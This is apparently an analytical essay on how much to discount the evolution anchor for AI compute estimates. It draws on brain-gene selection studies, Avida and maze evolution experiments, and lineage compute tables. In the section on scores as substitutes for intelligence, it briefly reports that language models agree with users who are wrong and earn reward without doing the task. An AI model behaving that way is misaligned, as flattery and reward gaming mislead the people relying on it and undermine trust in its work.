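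Wang and colleagues have the better evidence on brain genes as a group, because they compare thousands of genes. They suggest that brain proteins interact with so many others that most changes to them are harmful. A few brain genes could still have evolved quickly, and the best-known candidate is *ASPM*. People without a working copy of it have very small brains. Vallender and Lahn describe signs of positive selection on *ASPM* throughout the lineage from early primates to humans. They also caution that researchers have rarely linked the evidence for selection to the evidence for a role in the brain by testing what a particular mutation does. *ASPM* and the other genes behind this condition appear to control cell division, which matters in every tissue.

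In *Systematic detection of brain protein-coding genes under positive selection during primate evolution*, Dumas, Malesys and Bourgeron (2021) repeated the comparison with 11,667 genes and a reconstruction of the common ancestor of primates. Of the 427 genes under the tightest constraint, 299 were related to the brain. Of the 352 with the strongest signs of positive selection, 139 (39%) were, which is fewer than expected. The definition of brain-related was also broad, covering any gene that was active at synapses, unusually active in the brain, or involved in a brain disease. One of the 139 is *BRCA1*, a DNA-repair gene better known for its role in breast cancer.

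Some of the disagreement arises because scans cover different periods. *Recent Adaptive Events in Human Brain Revealed by Meta-Analysis* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2013) combined 27 earlier studies and found that genes highly active in the nervous system were over-represented among those identified as selected in scans of variation among living people. Those scans detect only fairly recent selection. According to Vallender and Lahn, they can't detect the mutations that enlarged the brain, because everyone now shares them. Like the ancient DNA, the scans cover the period after most of the increase in brain size.

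### Fast-changing switches

Changes in when and where genes are active may have shaped the human brain more than changes in proteins did. King and Wilson proposed this in 1975 for the differences between humans and chimpanzees generally. Protein scans can't test the idea, because they detect selection by comparison with silent mutations, which exist only in protein-coding genes.

For the rest of the genome, geneticists look for stretches of DNA that stayed almost the same across mammals and then changed quickly in humans. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* (2025) counts about 3,000 of these human accelerated regions, averaging 260 letters each. About 96% lie outside protein-coding DNA, and almost half are enhancers, which raise the activity of a gene. Mice given the human version of one such enhancer grew a larger cortex. The human version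 of another altered a gene in a way that suggests a role in limbs. *Evolution and dysfunction of human cognitive and social traits* (2022) attributes most accelerated regions to positive selection rather than to a bias in DNA repair that favours the letters G and C regardless of their effect on fitness.

Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2025), in *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes*, dropped the requirement that a region be stable beforehand. They searched complete genomes for the segments that had changed most since the common ancestor with chimpanzees and found 1,596, covering 0.05% of the human genome. Unusually high mutation rates explain part of this change, but the regions also have more fixed differences than those rates predict, as expected if selection had spread some of them long ago. Several acted as enhancers in cells from the developing brain, and others in heart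 muscle cells. By the same criteria, chimpanzees have 2,517 fast-changing regions and bonobos 2,403, so this kind of rapid change isn't unique to the lineage with the largest brain.

These regions are linked to more than the brain. *The trait-specific timing of accelerated genomic change in the human lineage* (2025) found several sets of them enriched for links to psychiatric, respiratory and metabolic traits, and to the area of the visual cortex. *Gene Promoter Evolution Targets the Center of the Human Protein Interaction Network* describes an earlier scan of promoters, the stretches of DNA where cells start reading a gene, which found signs of positive selection near genes for neural functions and for nutrition. Brain-related traits are therefore more prominent in scans of regulatory DNA than in scans of proteins, but they appear alongside traits related to diet, lungs and metabolism.

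Protein scans can also leave out new genes. Dumas and colleagues tested only genes with a single counterpart in each species, because duplicated genes are under looser constraint. This excluded genes that arose by duplication in humans. They mention three such genes, including *NOTCH2NLA*, that increase the production of neurons in mouse brains. *Accelerated Recruitment of New Brain Development Genes into the Human Genome* (Zhang, Landback and colleagues, 2011) found that evolutionarily young genes are over-represented in the neocortex of human fetuses and infants.

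### What a count of adaptive changes measures

A count of adaptive substitutions gives equal weight to a mutation that protects against a deadly virus and one that slightly improves memory. By Haldane's calculation, both substitutions require about the same number of deaths, so the count is a fair first measure of how a population's limited capacity for selection was used. By this measure, selection on proteins in human ancestors acted mostly outside the nervous system.

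But the count is a poor guide to how much each organ improved. One change to a genetic switch that controls cortex growth could matter more than a hundred changes to smell receptors. Brain size also probably depends on thousands of genes. Selection can change such a trait without fixing many variants, so counts of fixed changes could miss much of the selection on it.

Scans can also overstate selection for cognition if they count every change in a brain gene towards it. Such a change may instead sharpen vision, keep a virus out of neurons or improve the same protein's function in the liver. The overstatement is even larger under the narrow definition of intelligence.

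Nearly all of this evidence comes from mammals, and most of it from apes, while Cotra's estimate is based on animals as simple as nematodes. Enard and colleagues cite earlier estimates that 57% of amino-acid changes were adaptive in a fruit fly and 13% in humans. Selection may therefore work more efficiently in small, abundant animals, but these figures do not show which organs it improved.

Brain genes evolved slowly because of selection. If silent changes are neutral, Wang and colleagues' ratio of 0.16 means that selection removed at least 84% of the protein-changing mutations in brain genes on the human line, compared with 78% in the average gene. Some of those mutations would have impaired learning or memory. Dumas and colleagues found that tightly constrained genes are more often involved in intellectual disability than positively selected genes are. Removing such mutations counts as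 selection for cognition, but it only keeps an existing brain working. Selection has to repeat this every generation because copying DNA introduces errors, whereas a developer can copy a trained network exactly.

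## Simulated evolution with direct and indirect rewards for intelligence

Any discount to the evolution anchor assumes that a search aimed at cognition needs less computation than a search aimed at survival. Researchers can test this assumption with computer programs that evolve by copying themselves with occasional errors. They can't replay the history of life with a stronger reward for intelligence, but they can rerun these programs under whatever rewards they choose.

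### Logic operations in Avida

Avida is a software platform for breeding small self-copying programs. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues filled it with 3,600 copies of one program, a loop of 50 instructions that could copy itself but do nothing else useful. Copying sometimes changes, adds or drops an instruction, and about one in five of the first program's offspring had a mutation. Each new copy replaces its parent or a neighbouring program, so programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants.

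Programs need energy to run, and they earn extra by performing logic operations on numbers from their surroundings. Their only logic instruction is NAND, which outputs 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. They have to build every other operation by chaining NANDs and moving numbers to the right places at the right times. The hardest of the nine rewarded operations, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. It takes at least five NANDs, and the shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions. The rewards rise with difficulty. The two simplest operations each double the rate at which a program gains energy, and EQU multiplies it by 32.

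After about 16,000 generations, 23 of 50 populations had evolved EQU. Another 50 populations earned extra energy only for EQU, and none evolved it, even though each tried an average of 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million in the populations with graded rewards. They tried more because their programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster.

The populations with graded rewards tried about 27 million programs for each success, while the others tried more than a billion without success. With no successes in a billion attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about three in a billion (95% confidence). Graded rewards therefore made the search at least 13 times as efficient, and possibly far more.

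Programs get no energy for EQU until all its parts work together, so selection can't preserve a partial version for its own sake. The researchers traced the full ancestry of one population that evolved EQU. Its first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those were also necessary for simpler operations that were already earning energy.

No particular simpler operation was essential. When the researchers withdrew the reward for one or two of the eight simpler operations, trying every combination, 124 of 360 populations (34%) still evolved EQU. The rate with all the rewards was 46%, but chance could explain the difference. Some routes to EQU also included harmful mutations. In the traced population, one mutation disabled NAND and cut the program's fitness by more than half. The next mutation produced EQU, and EQU stopped working when the researchers reversed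 the harmful one.

These results favour selecting for cognition only if the objective rewards easier tasks as well as very hard ones. The simpler operations are also information processing, so the successful populations had a cognitive objective with easy, medium and hard tasks, much like the smooth series of intelligence tests that Legg proposed. The unsuccessful populations were rewarded only for a single very hard cognitive task.

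### Parasites that made simple programs vulnerable

Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, used Avida to test a less direct kind of selection. Programs still had to perform a logic operation to obtain resources, but harder operations brought no more resources than easy ones. They added parasites to half of the populations. A parasite could infect any program that shared an operation with it, and it took 80% of the infected program's processing time. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without.

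A host could escape infection by switching to an operation that the parasites couldn't perform. Parasites evolved to perform four or five operations each, so returning to an old operation rarely helped, and hosts had to find new ones, which were usually harder. When the researchers kept only one host type and one parasite type at each step, parasites gained little from keeping the operations of past hosts, and hosts became no more complex than they did without parasites.

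| Experiment | What earned energy or resources | Length in updates (Avida's unit of time) | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenski and colleagues | All nine operations, more for harder ones | 100,000 | 23 of 50 |
| Lenski and colleagues | The same, without one or two simpler operations | 100,000 | 124 of 360 |
| Lenski and colleagues | EQU only | 100,000 | 0 of 50 |
| Zaman and colleagues, no parasites | Any operation, with no more for harder ones | 500,000 | 0 of 50 |
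| Zaman and colleagues, with parasites | Any operation, with no more for harder ones | 500,000 | 17 of 50 |

The first and fourth rows give the closest comparison between rewarding cognition and rewarding only what survival requires. After adjusting for run length, graded rewards produced EQU at least 38 times as often. This figure is rough because the two experiments also differed in their starting programs and in how programs obtained resources.

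In this experiment, an arms race between hosts and parasites produced more complex computation without any reward for it, although Shulman and Bostrom used such a race as their example of selection unrelated to thinking. But the parasites attacked through the logic operations, so hosts could escape only by computing something different. A mammal can resist a virus through a change in one surface protein, so most of the protein adaptation that viruses drove probably contributed little to intelligence.

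Avida has also produced abilities that nobody planned. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* describes programs that unexpectedly evolved a way to count their steps in an experiment not designed around measuring distance.

### A maze with misleading dead ends

Even a graded score can point a search in the wrong direction. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot could sense nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. In one version, a network scored higher the closer its robot finished to the goal. The maze had dead ends that stopped just short of the goal, and the real route first led away from it. Computer scientists call such a score deceptive, because improving it takes the search further from a solution.

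The alternative, called novelty search, ignores the goal. It scores a robot higher the farther it finishes from the nearest final positions of other robots, including an archive of the most unusual positions so far. Each run could test up to 250,000 networks.

On the harder of two mazes, goal-based search found a solution in 3 of 40 runs, no better than random selection, which found one in 4 of 40. Novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40. Counting failed runs, goal-based search used about 3 million trials per success, more than 70 times the roughly 42,000 that novelty search used. On the easier maze, goal-based and novelty search both succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed a third as many trials.

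The robots that eventually reached the goal descended from robots that had finished in places that would have earned low goal-based scores. Natural selection for something other than intelligence may similarly have built parts that intelligence later needed. Much of the growth in mammals' brains during the Eocene served vision, balance and coordination. If a breeder had scored those animals on abstract reasoning, they might all have scored zero, leaving the breeder no basis for choosing among them.

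One limit of this argument for indirect selection is that novelty search worked partly because the maze was enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and selection on the goal-based score succeeded in 2. A robot could then score highly for novelty by wandering off in a new direction outside the maze, without becoming any better at getting through it. The space of possible animals is more like the open maze, because animals can differ in countless ways without being cleverer.

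The researchers also chose to measure a robot's novelty by where it finished, which is closely related to reaching the goal. When they measured novelty by distance from the goal alone, novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

Natural selection also differs from novelty search, because an unusual behaviour disappears if its carriers leave no descendants. The maze experiment therefore shows that a goal-based score can work worse than searching for new behaviour, but not that selection for survival would work better than the score. A score that measured progress along the corridors instead of straight-line distance would also have avoided the problem, because it would have risen all the way to the goal. The researchers could have written that score because they had a map of the maze, but nobody knows the route to general intelligence well enough to write an equivalent one.

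### Recent experiments with survival, arms races and test scores

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) rewarded only survival and reproduction. They simulated worlds, sometimes with 60,000 agents or more, in which each agent had its own small neural network. Agents that gathered enough food and water could make mutated copies of themselves, and those that ran out died.

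In a world with a beach, agents that strayed inland died of thirst and left their biomass on dry land, so the water gradually ran out of food. Most populations of agents without a compass died out. When agents had a compass, some evolved to walk inland, eat the remains and return to the water. This happened in every run on maps of at least 256 by 256 squares, but less reliably on smaller maps. Agents that could see evolved to find food with less wandering, and about three-quarters of their attacks killed another agent.

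These agents had no memory, so they could not learn during their lives. They evolved fixed responses, which count as intelligence only on the broad definition. The experiment had no comparison group trained directly on finding food, so it can't show whether a direct score would have been faster.

In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) removed the fitness score from an evolutionary algorithm and let programs survive if they could cover the energy requirements of their own length and stay within resource limits. Evolution continued in 7 of 12 runs, meaning that enough new genetic changes persisted for at least 500 generations, but the complexity of the programs' behaviour levelled off at about the same value in all seven. In a second experiment, letting programs change their surroundings did not increase complexity. The paper is short and reports few runs, so it is weak evidence on its own, but Lehman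 and Stanley had already noted that innovation tends to slow down in artificial worlds where survival is the only goal.

*Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a system that mixes direct and indirect rewards. Agents built on language models gain wealth when they contribute to successful attempts at a task and lose it when they are unhelpful or idle. The system removes agents whose wealth falls below zero and makes altered copies of rich ones. Nobody scores the population as a whole, but wealth still depends on success at tasks, so the selection is closer to a cognitive objective than to survival in the wild.

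*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used explicit scores to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash one another. A language model wrote the programs and proposed changes to them. Programs evolved against a fixed opponent collectively beat or tied with 283 of 294 human-written programs, but any single one beat only about 28%. When each new program instead had to compete against all the previous champions, the programs improved over many rounds against human-written opponents they had never faced. Direct scoring worked in both cases, but scoring against a fixed opponent produced specialists.

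Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, had a coding agent, a program that solves software problems with the help of a language model, rewrite its own code. They scored each new version on standard programming tasks. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on one benchmark and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another. The system kept an archive of all working versions and favoured parents with high scores and few descendants, so a weaker version could still lead to a later improvement. It did better than a system that always built on its latest version.

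The most successful arrangement in that experiment combined a direct cognitive score with some protection for intermediate steps, which the maze result suggests can be lost when selection uses a score alone. But the last three systems relied on language models already trained on a vast amount of text, so their speed can't be compared with that of evolution starting from scratch.

### Task errors compared with births and deaths

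AI developers usually train a neural network by gradient descent instead of breeding. For example, a network predicts the next word of a text, and the software measures the error. The software then calculates how changing each of the network's parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) would affect the error, adjusts them all slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process with the next batch of text.

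A mutation changes parameters at random. For a small change of a given size, the improvement is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the change and the best possible direction. If a network has d parameters and a mutation changes them all, the typical size of that cosine is about 1/√d. For a network with 20,000 parameters, about the size of those Bejjani and colleagues evolved, a typical mutation moves the network about 1/140 as far in the best direction as a gradient step of the same size, and half of mutations move it the wrong way. For a network with a billion parameters, the fraction is about 1/32,000. Calculating the best direction takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. Sexual populations make up some of this difference, because recombination brings good mutations together.

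Births and deaths also reflect every trait. A chickadee may die because it forgot where its seeds were, or because it met a hawk or caught a disease. If half the birds die and memory has the selection gradient of 0.17 estimated earlier, the survivors' memories are on average 0.17 standard deviations better than the whole population's. If an experimenter instead removed the half with the worst memories, the survivors' memories would be about 0.8 standard deviations better, so memory would improve almost five times as fast with the same number of deaths. Chickadees are one of the strongest known cases of natural selection on cognition, so the advantage of a direct score is probably larger in most species.

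What an animal learns is also lost when it dies, unless others copy it. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, distinguishes learning within a lifetime from the changes that evolution passes on through genes. The evolution anchor counts the computation of every brain, and much of that computation went into learning things, such as a territory, that the next generation had to learn again. In a trained network, by contrast, each update builds on all the earlier ones.

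Hannun nevertheless argues for more research on evolutionary methods, because far more of the computation behind human intelligence went into evolution than into any one person's learning. Researchers who specify less in advance are also less likely to build in wrong assumptions. But he accepts that a less directed search will probably waste much more computation on uninteresting behaviour.

These comparisons leave out that gradient descent needs a score that changes when the network changes slightly. In the Avida runs that rewarded only EQU, every program that couldn't perform EQU earned the same reward, so a gradient would have been zero too. Gradient descent can also get stuck in a dead end, as the robots did, because it follows the local slope.

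### Scores as substitutes for intelligence

One objection is that training scores do not measure intelligence either. Zare (2026) argues in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* that predicting the next word is only a substitute for knowledge, and that human ratings are only a substitute for what people need, so a system can do well on either without having the intended ability. According to Zare, this gap explains why language models state falsehoods confidently, agree with users who are wrong, and find ways to earn reward without doing the task. Zare also cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues in which heavy training against a learned score kept raising that score while performance on the real goal began to fall. Natural selection has no such target, so Zare proposes evolving machine intelligence in a simulated ecology where units survive by managing energy.

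The objection does limit how much computation a developer can save. Computation used after a score has stopped tracking the intended ability is wasted or even harmful. A model can also lower its error by memorising its training examples. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the training data of language models probably included tasks from their first benchmark, which is partly why they also used a second, less common one. The narrow specialists in Core War are another example, since they had adapted to one opponent.

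But reproduction is a worse proxy for intelligence than any of these scores. Some parasites have survived and reproduced without any nervous system, and natural selection rewards that as readily as it rewards a crow. Zare's ecology also has a selection criterion that someone has to design, as the paper says, although it measures energy use, not human approval. The paper reports no experiments, and the plateau Sharma found is a reason to doubt that removing the score is enough to keep complexity growing.

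Developers can also correct a substitute that has started to fail, by testing a network on text it has never seen or replacing a task it has learned to game. Kumar and colleagues obtained more general programs by changing the opponents while keeping the objective of winning.

### When a direct objective saves computation

A direct cognitive objective saves computation only when it rewards partial progress along a path that leads to the goal. Rewarding only EQU failed, but when simpler tasks were also rewarded, almost half of the populations evolved it. In the maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than random selection.

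Predicting text probably rewards partial ability at almost every stage. Some words follow from spelling and grammar, some depend on facts, and some, such as the next line of a proof, depend on reasoning. A small improvement in any of these abilities lowers the error a little. Language models have gained a wide range of skills through this training, which is evidence that such improvements can continue for a long way. If progress stalls, a developer can add easier or more varied tasks, whereas in nature an intermediate step survived only if it happened to help an animal, or at least did it little harm.

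Some selection for other traits produced parts that intelligence later used, so not all computation outside selection for cognition was wasted. How much a developer would have to replace depends on how many of those parts engineers can build directly or copy from what is already known about brains.

The ratios from these experiments, at least 13 and 38 in Avida and more than 70 in the maze, are poor guides to the compute saved in evolving a human-level mind, because EQU takes only about twenty instructions and the maze has only two dimensions. A harder goal needs more intermediate steps, which could make graded rewards far more valuable, but it also creates more points where a badly chosen score can lead the search into a dead end.

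## How much to subtract from the compute estimate

The tasks used in simulated evolution are too small to show how much computation a developer could save in building a human-level mind, so any discount on the evolution anchor has to be estimated from evidence about real animals. The discount depends on which animals' brains should be counted and how weakly selection favoured better brains.

### The count for each lineage

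Cotra multiplied a length of time by the number of animals alive and the computation each one performs. The table repeats this calculation for narrower groups. A human brain weighs about 1,400 grams, and Cotra assumed it performs 10^15 FLOP/s. If computation scales with weight, a gram of brain performs about 7 × 10^11 FLOP/s. At that rate, a fish with a 10-milligram brain performs 7 × 10^9 FLOP/s, a mouse with a 450-milligram brain 3 × 10^11, and a monkey with a 30-gram brain 2 × 10^13.

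| Group | Time | Alive at once | FLOP/s each | Total FLOP | Orders of magnitude below 10^41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All animals (Cotra's worms) | 10^16 seconds | 10^21 | 10^4 | 10^41 | 0 |
| Vertebrates | 500 million years (1.6 × 10^16 seconds) | 10^15 (assumption) | 7 × 10^9 | 10^41 | 0 |
| Mammals | 200 million years (6 × 10^15 seconds) | 10^11 (assumption) | 3 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^38 | 2.7 |
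| Primates | 60 million years (2 × 10^15 seconds) | 10^8 (assumption) | 2 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^36 | 4.4 |
| Human ancestors | 6 million years (2 × 10^14 seconds) | 10^5 (assumption) | 10^15 | 2 × 10^34 | 6.7 |

Nobody knows how many vertebrates, mammals or primates lived at a typical moment in the past, so these population figures are round guesses. The vertebrate guess works out to two small fish per square metre of the Earth's surface, and the mammal guess to nearly 700 animals per square kilometre of land. If a guess is off by a factor of ten, so is the total for that group.

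On these numbers, leaving out the worms does little to lower the compute estimate, because small fish perform as much computation as all the worms do. Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* quotes a similar remark by Cotra, that the animals with the fewest neurons seem to do roughly as much brain computation in total as the animals with the largest brains. Dismissing the anchor as a count of worms is therefore too simple. Fish can learn, and the guppy experiments found plenty of genetic variation in brain size.

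The total falls quickly after that, because mammals and primates are both rarer and more recent. For human ancestors since the split from chimpanzees, the calculation is

10^5 individuals × 10^15 FLOP/s × 2 × 10^14 seconds = 2 × 10^34 FLOP

This is nearly seven orders of magnitude below the anchor. The population is also a guess, ten times the effective population size of 10,000 used in the drift calculation for human brains. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of people before farming at less than 10^7. Even if 10^7 people had been alive for the whole six million years, the total would be only 2 × 10^36.

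A different count includes only the species on the human line, all the way back. Animals in other species passed no genes to human ancestors, so the results of selection there never reached them. Suppose the line consisted of a billion small fish for 200 million years, then 100 million mouse-sized mammals for 150 million years, then a million monkeys for 60 million years, and finally the human ancestors in the table. Together they would have performed about 2 × 10^35 FLOP, 5.7 orders of magnitude below the anchor. The worm-like ancestors before the fish add almost nothing, even if there were a trillion of them.

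This count may be too strict. Other species were the predators, prey and rivals that made better brains useful. And if intelligence evolved by luck, in only a few of the many lineages that could have produced it, the unsuccessful lineages were part of the search. A developer who can't tell in advance which line will succeed would have to spend compute on some of the failures.

### What the last six million years leave out

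The 2 × 10^34 FLOP figure for human ancestors estimates only the compute needed to evolve human intelligence from an ape's brain. Australopiths already had about 450 cubic centimetres of brain tissue, with a neocortex, good colour vision, hands under fine control and a genetic programme that builds all of this from one cell. A developer who wanted to use the figure would need to start with a system as capable as an ape.

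Some earlier evolutionary steps may also have been much harder than they look. Eyes evolved in many lineages with very different designs, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that they all use proteins called opsins and some regulatory genes that the common ancestor already had. The many origins of eyes are therefore weaker evidence that eyes are easy to evolve. Some obscure mechanism in the ancestor of octopuses and humans could likewise be essential to intelligence and have been very hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom also cite the computer scientist Eric Baum, who argued in 2004 that part of the relevant progress came before neurons, because the organisation of genomes already gave evolution a good way to represent possible designs.

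Including the compute for that early work could bring the estimate back nearly to the full anchor. Suppose evolution needed all the worms of the first 100 million years to arrive at good neurons and a good way of wiring them. At 10^25 FLOP/s for 3 × 10^15 seconds, that stage alone would take 3 × 10^40 FLOP, half an order of magnitude below 10^41. The compute needed for the later stages would then make little difference to the estimate, however small it was.

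A developer can probably skip most of this stage, because artificial neural networks already copy the basic idea of a neuron and gradient descent already adjusts the connections between them. Worden's limit would make nearly all of those 3 × 10^40 FLOP redundant, but the early computation is harder to dismiss under the looser limit of Hledík and colleagues.

Lin's *Biological anchors external review* gives the best reason for doubt. Nobody knows how to describe a set of possible designs that contains something able to grow into general intelligence and that a computer could search efficiently. Ahuja and Schmidt quote Lin as saying that brains have a more complicated network of connections than the neural networks of 2020, with signals running both forwards and back, and a structure that changes over an animal's life. If those features matter, the evolution of early worms and fish narrowed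 the search in a way that developers may not have matched. Neither Lin nor Ahuja and Schmidt put a number on this.

### Factors that count the same waste twice

The evidence on weak selection contains several large ratios, and it is tempting to multiply them together.

| Measurement | Ratio | What it already allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in chickadee fitness, compared with the part that spatial memory explains | about 30 | Luck, disease, and every other trait |
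| Gain from removing the birds with the worst memories, compared with the gain from natural deaths | about 5 | The same |
| Advantage of better memory in a drought, compared with its long-run average (invented example) | 100 | Ordinary years and the drawbacks of a larger brain |
| Length of Gingerich's fossil series, compared with the periods when brains grew | 2.7 | Long pauses |
| Median selection on traits in living populations, compared with long-run selection on human brain size | 800 | Pauses, reversals and drawbacks |

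Multiplying these ratios gives a meaningless product (about 30 million, or 7.5 orders of magnitude), because most of them measure the same waste. The top two come from the same chickadee deaths and differ only in whether they compare variation or improvement. The factor of 800 compares a long-run average with a typical short-run measurement, so it already includes the pauses in brain growth. The drought factor applies only if someone mistakes selection measured in a drought for the average. The genomic evidence doesn't add a separate factor either. Some deaths that could have selected for better brains instead drove adaptation to viruses, but the first ratio already includes chickadees that die of disease.

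Using one number for all of this, the average selection gradient over the long run, is safer. If a direct memory score alone decided which half of the chickadees died, their memory would improve almost five times as fast. That figure is the survivors' advantage under such selection, 0.8, divided by the gradient of 0.17. By the same formula, a gradient of 0.02 would mean a 40-fold saving. Nearly all the field studies would be too small to reliably detect selection that weak, since doing so would take about 20,000 animals.

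Combining this ratio with the count for each lineage gives a range.

| Case | Computation counted | Long-run gradient | Saving from a direct score | FLOP left | Orders of magnitude subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | All animals, 10^41 | 0.17 | 5 | 2 × 10^40 | 0.7 |
| Middle | Mammals, 2 × 10^38 | 0.02 | 40 | 5 × 10^36 | 4.3 |
| Generous | Species on the human line, 2 × 10^35 | 0.02 | 40 | 5 × 10^33 | 7.3 |
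| Improving an ape only | Human ancestors, 2 × 10^34 | 0.0002 | 4,000 | 5 × 10^30 | 10.3 |

As explained above, the bottom row is not an estimate for the whole search. Its saving is also too large, because the slowdown in the guppies and fruit flies suggests that no breeder could keep up the initial pace for thousands of generations. The 40-fold saving has the same problem to a lesser degree.

The discount is between one and seven orders of magnitude, with a middle estimate of about four. Most of the range comes from the choice of lineage. Most of the biological evidence concerns the strength of selection, which accounts for less than one order of magnitude in the cautious case and 1.6 in the other two. Better field studies of learning would therefore narrow the estimate less than knowing whether a developer has to repeat the evolution of worms and fish.

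Savings from other causes are additional. Shulman and Bostrom think that a test could measure an animal's competence with far fewer operations than its brain performs in a lifetime. If an hour in a well-designed environment were as informative about an ape's competence as 20 years of its life, the test would need about 175,000 times less computation. For a worm that lives a few days, the saving would be closer to 100-fold. Gradient descent could save even more. A developer would get these savings even if evolution had rewarded nothing but intelligence, so they are not evidence that selection for cognition was weak.

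A forecaster could also count part of a reduction twice by subtracting four orders of magnitude for weak selection and then applying the full five that Cotra's model allows for better algorithms. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would gradually reduce the computation needed to match evolution from 10^41 FLOP in 2020 to about 10^36 by 2100. The two reductions overlap because selecting for scores on cognitive tasks instead of survival is one of those algorithmic improvements.

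### Twenty-five orders of magnitude

Shulman and Bostrom wrote that, for all they knew, the reduction could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Subtracting 25 orders of magnitude from Cotra's anchor of 10^41 FLOP leaves 10^16 FLOP, which one human brain performs in ten seconds. A child's brain performs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in its first 18 years, and the child already benefits from everything evolution did. Unless a machine could learn much more efficiently than a child, the reduction can't be larger than about 17 orders of magnitude.

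Subtracting 25 orders of magnitude makes sense only from the top of the paper's own range, which comes to 3 × 10^51 FLOP over the year that its computer would run. That leaves 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of a large training run today. The top of the range assumes very detailed simulations of every neuron, so much of the reduction would come from using simpler ones, and Cotra's anchor already includes that part.

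Smaller reductions are easier to defend. Subtracting five orders of magnitude from 10^41 FLOP leaves 10^36, close to the middle case above. Subtracting ten leaves 10^31, about the bottom row's estimate for improving an ape and too little for the whole search unless developers already have a substitute for the ape. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that evolutionary algorithms might need savings of as many as 30 orders of magnitude to become practical, and doubted that the upper bound could fall that far.

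### The environment that brains react to

The anchor leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world in which brains evolved. Sempere gives the analogy of AlphaGo, the program that learned to play Go, which had to keep track of the board as well as run its neural network. Simulating an animal's neurons similarly requires computing what the animal sees and what happens when it moves. Lin adds that the simulation would also need some kind of body to connect each brain to its surroundings.

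Sempere gives two examples of how much compute it might take to simulate a world. The recommended hardware for Minecraft, a video game with a simple landscape, performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, while simulating an atmosphere in the detail that weather forecasters use takes a supercomputer. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running such hardware for the whole of animal evolution would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP for the game and 4 × 10^29 FLOP for an atmospheric simulation, both negligible compared with 10^41.

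But those are the costs of one world for all the animals on Earth to share. If every worm needed its own surroundings in as much detail as a game of Minecraft, the total would be

10^21 worms × 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 5 × 10^48 FLOP

This is almost eight orders of magnitude above the anchor. Giving every human ancestor a game of the same quality would take only 10^31 FLOP, about a two-thousandth of what their brains performed, because a human brain needs far more computation than the game does. A worm's brain needs far less than the game, so the computation needed to simulate the environment is a serious objection to a count that includes worms but a minor one to a count that starts with large brains.

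Cotra thought the model would probably account for most of the compute even in a rich simulated world, though she was not confident. A model that learns from text, images or video needs almost no computation for its environment, and programs that learn to play video games use about as much computation as the games themselves. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to find the simplest world that could produce intelligence, then gave up. They also noticed that any answer would defeat the purpose of the anchor, which is supposed to rest on what evolution did rather than on guesses about what might have been enough.

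The researcher Ege Erdil tried to avoid choosing a level of detail by treating the whole planet as a computer, as Ahuja and Schmidt recount. The calculation starts from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun and radiates back to space, about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as Landauer's limit, and at the temperature of outer space this energy could erase about 10^47 bits a year. Erdil then made four deductions:

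- two or three orders of magnitude because a single FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
- four or five because real physical systems are much less efficient than the limit
- two or three because most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution
- two because the Earth's surface is about a hundred times warmer than space, measured from absolute zero

About 10^36 FLOP a year remain, or 10^45 over a billion years. Astral Codex Ten gives the same figure for the evolution anchor, though the retrospective describes it as a count of animal brains.

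Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Landauer's limit with the efficiency of the human brain and then of the whole human body. They got 6 × 10^40 FLOP for the brain and 2 × 10^40 for the body, and adopted the lower figure as their upper bound. This energy-based figure is within a factor of five of Cotra's, which is reassuring, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Ahuja and Schmidt say they are unsure which of the planet's processes count as processing information. They also doubt that the method accounts for the computation needed to simulate an environment, because a computer can need more energy to simulate a process than the process itself uses.

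### Correcting for a lucky planet

The anchor also assumes that the Earth was not extraordinarily lucky. How safe that assumption is depends partly on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence, and Shulman and Bostrom describe two approaches. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. Every member of that group lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so the mere fact that humans exist is no evidence of how hard that was. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also treat their own existence as evidence for theories on which there are many observers. The universe contains far more observers if intelligence evolves easily, so people who accept this assumption should be almost certain that extreme luck was not involved.

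People who accept only the self-sampling assumption need other evidence, and the timing of evolution provides some. Suppose human intelligence required several hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson compares this to people trying to pick a series of locks in one hour, when we hear only from those who succeed. Among them, a lock that would normally take a million years takes about a quarter of an hour, the same as a lock that would normally take ten hours. Similarly, the hard steps are spread evenly over the available time, and the time left over is about as long as the gap between two steps.

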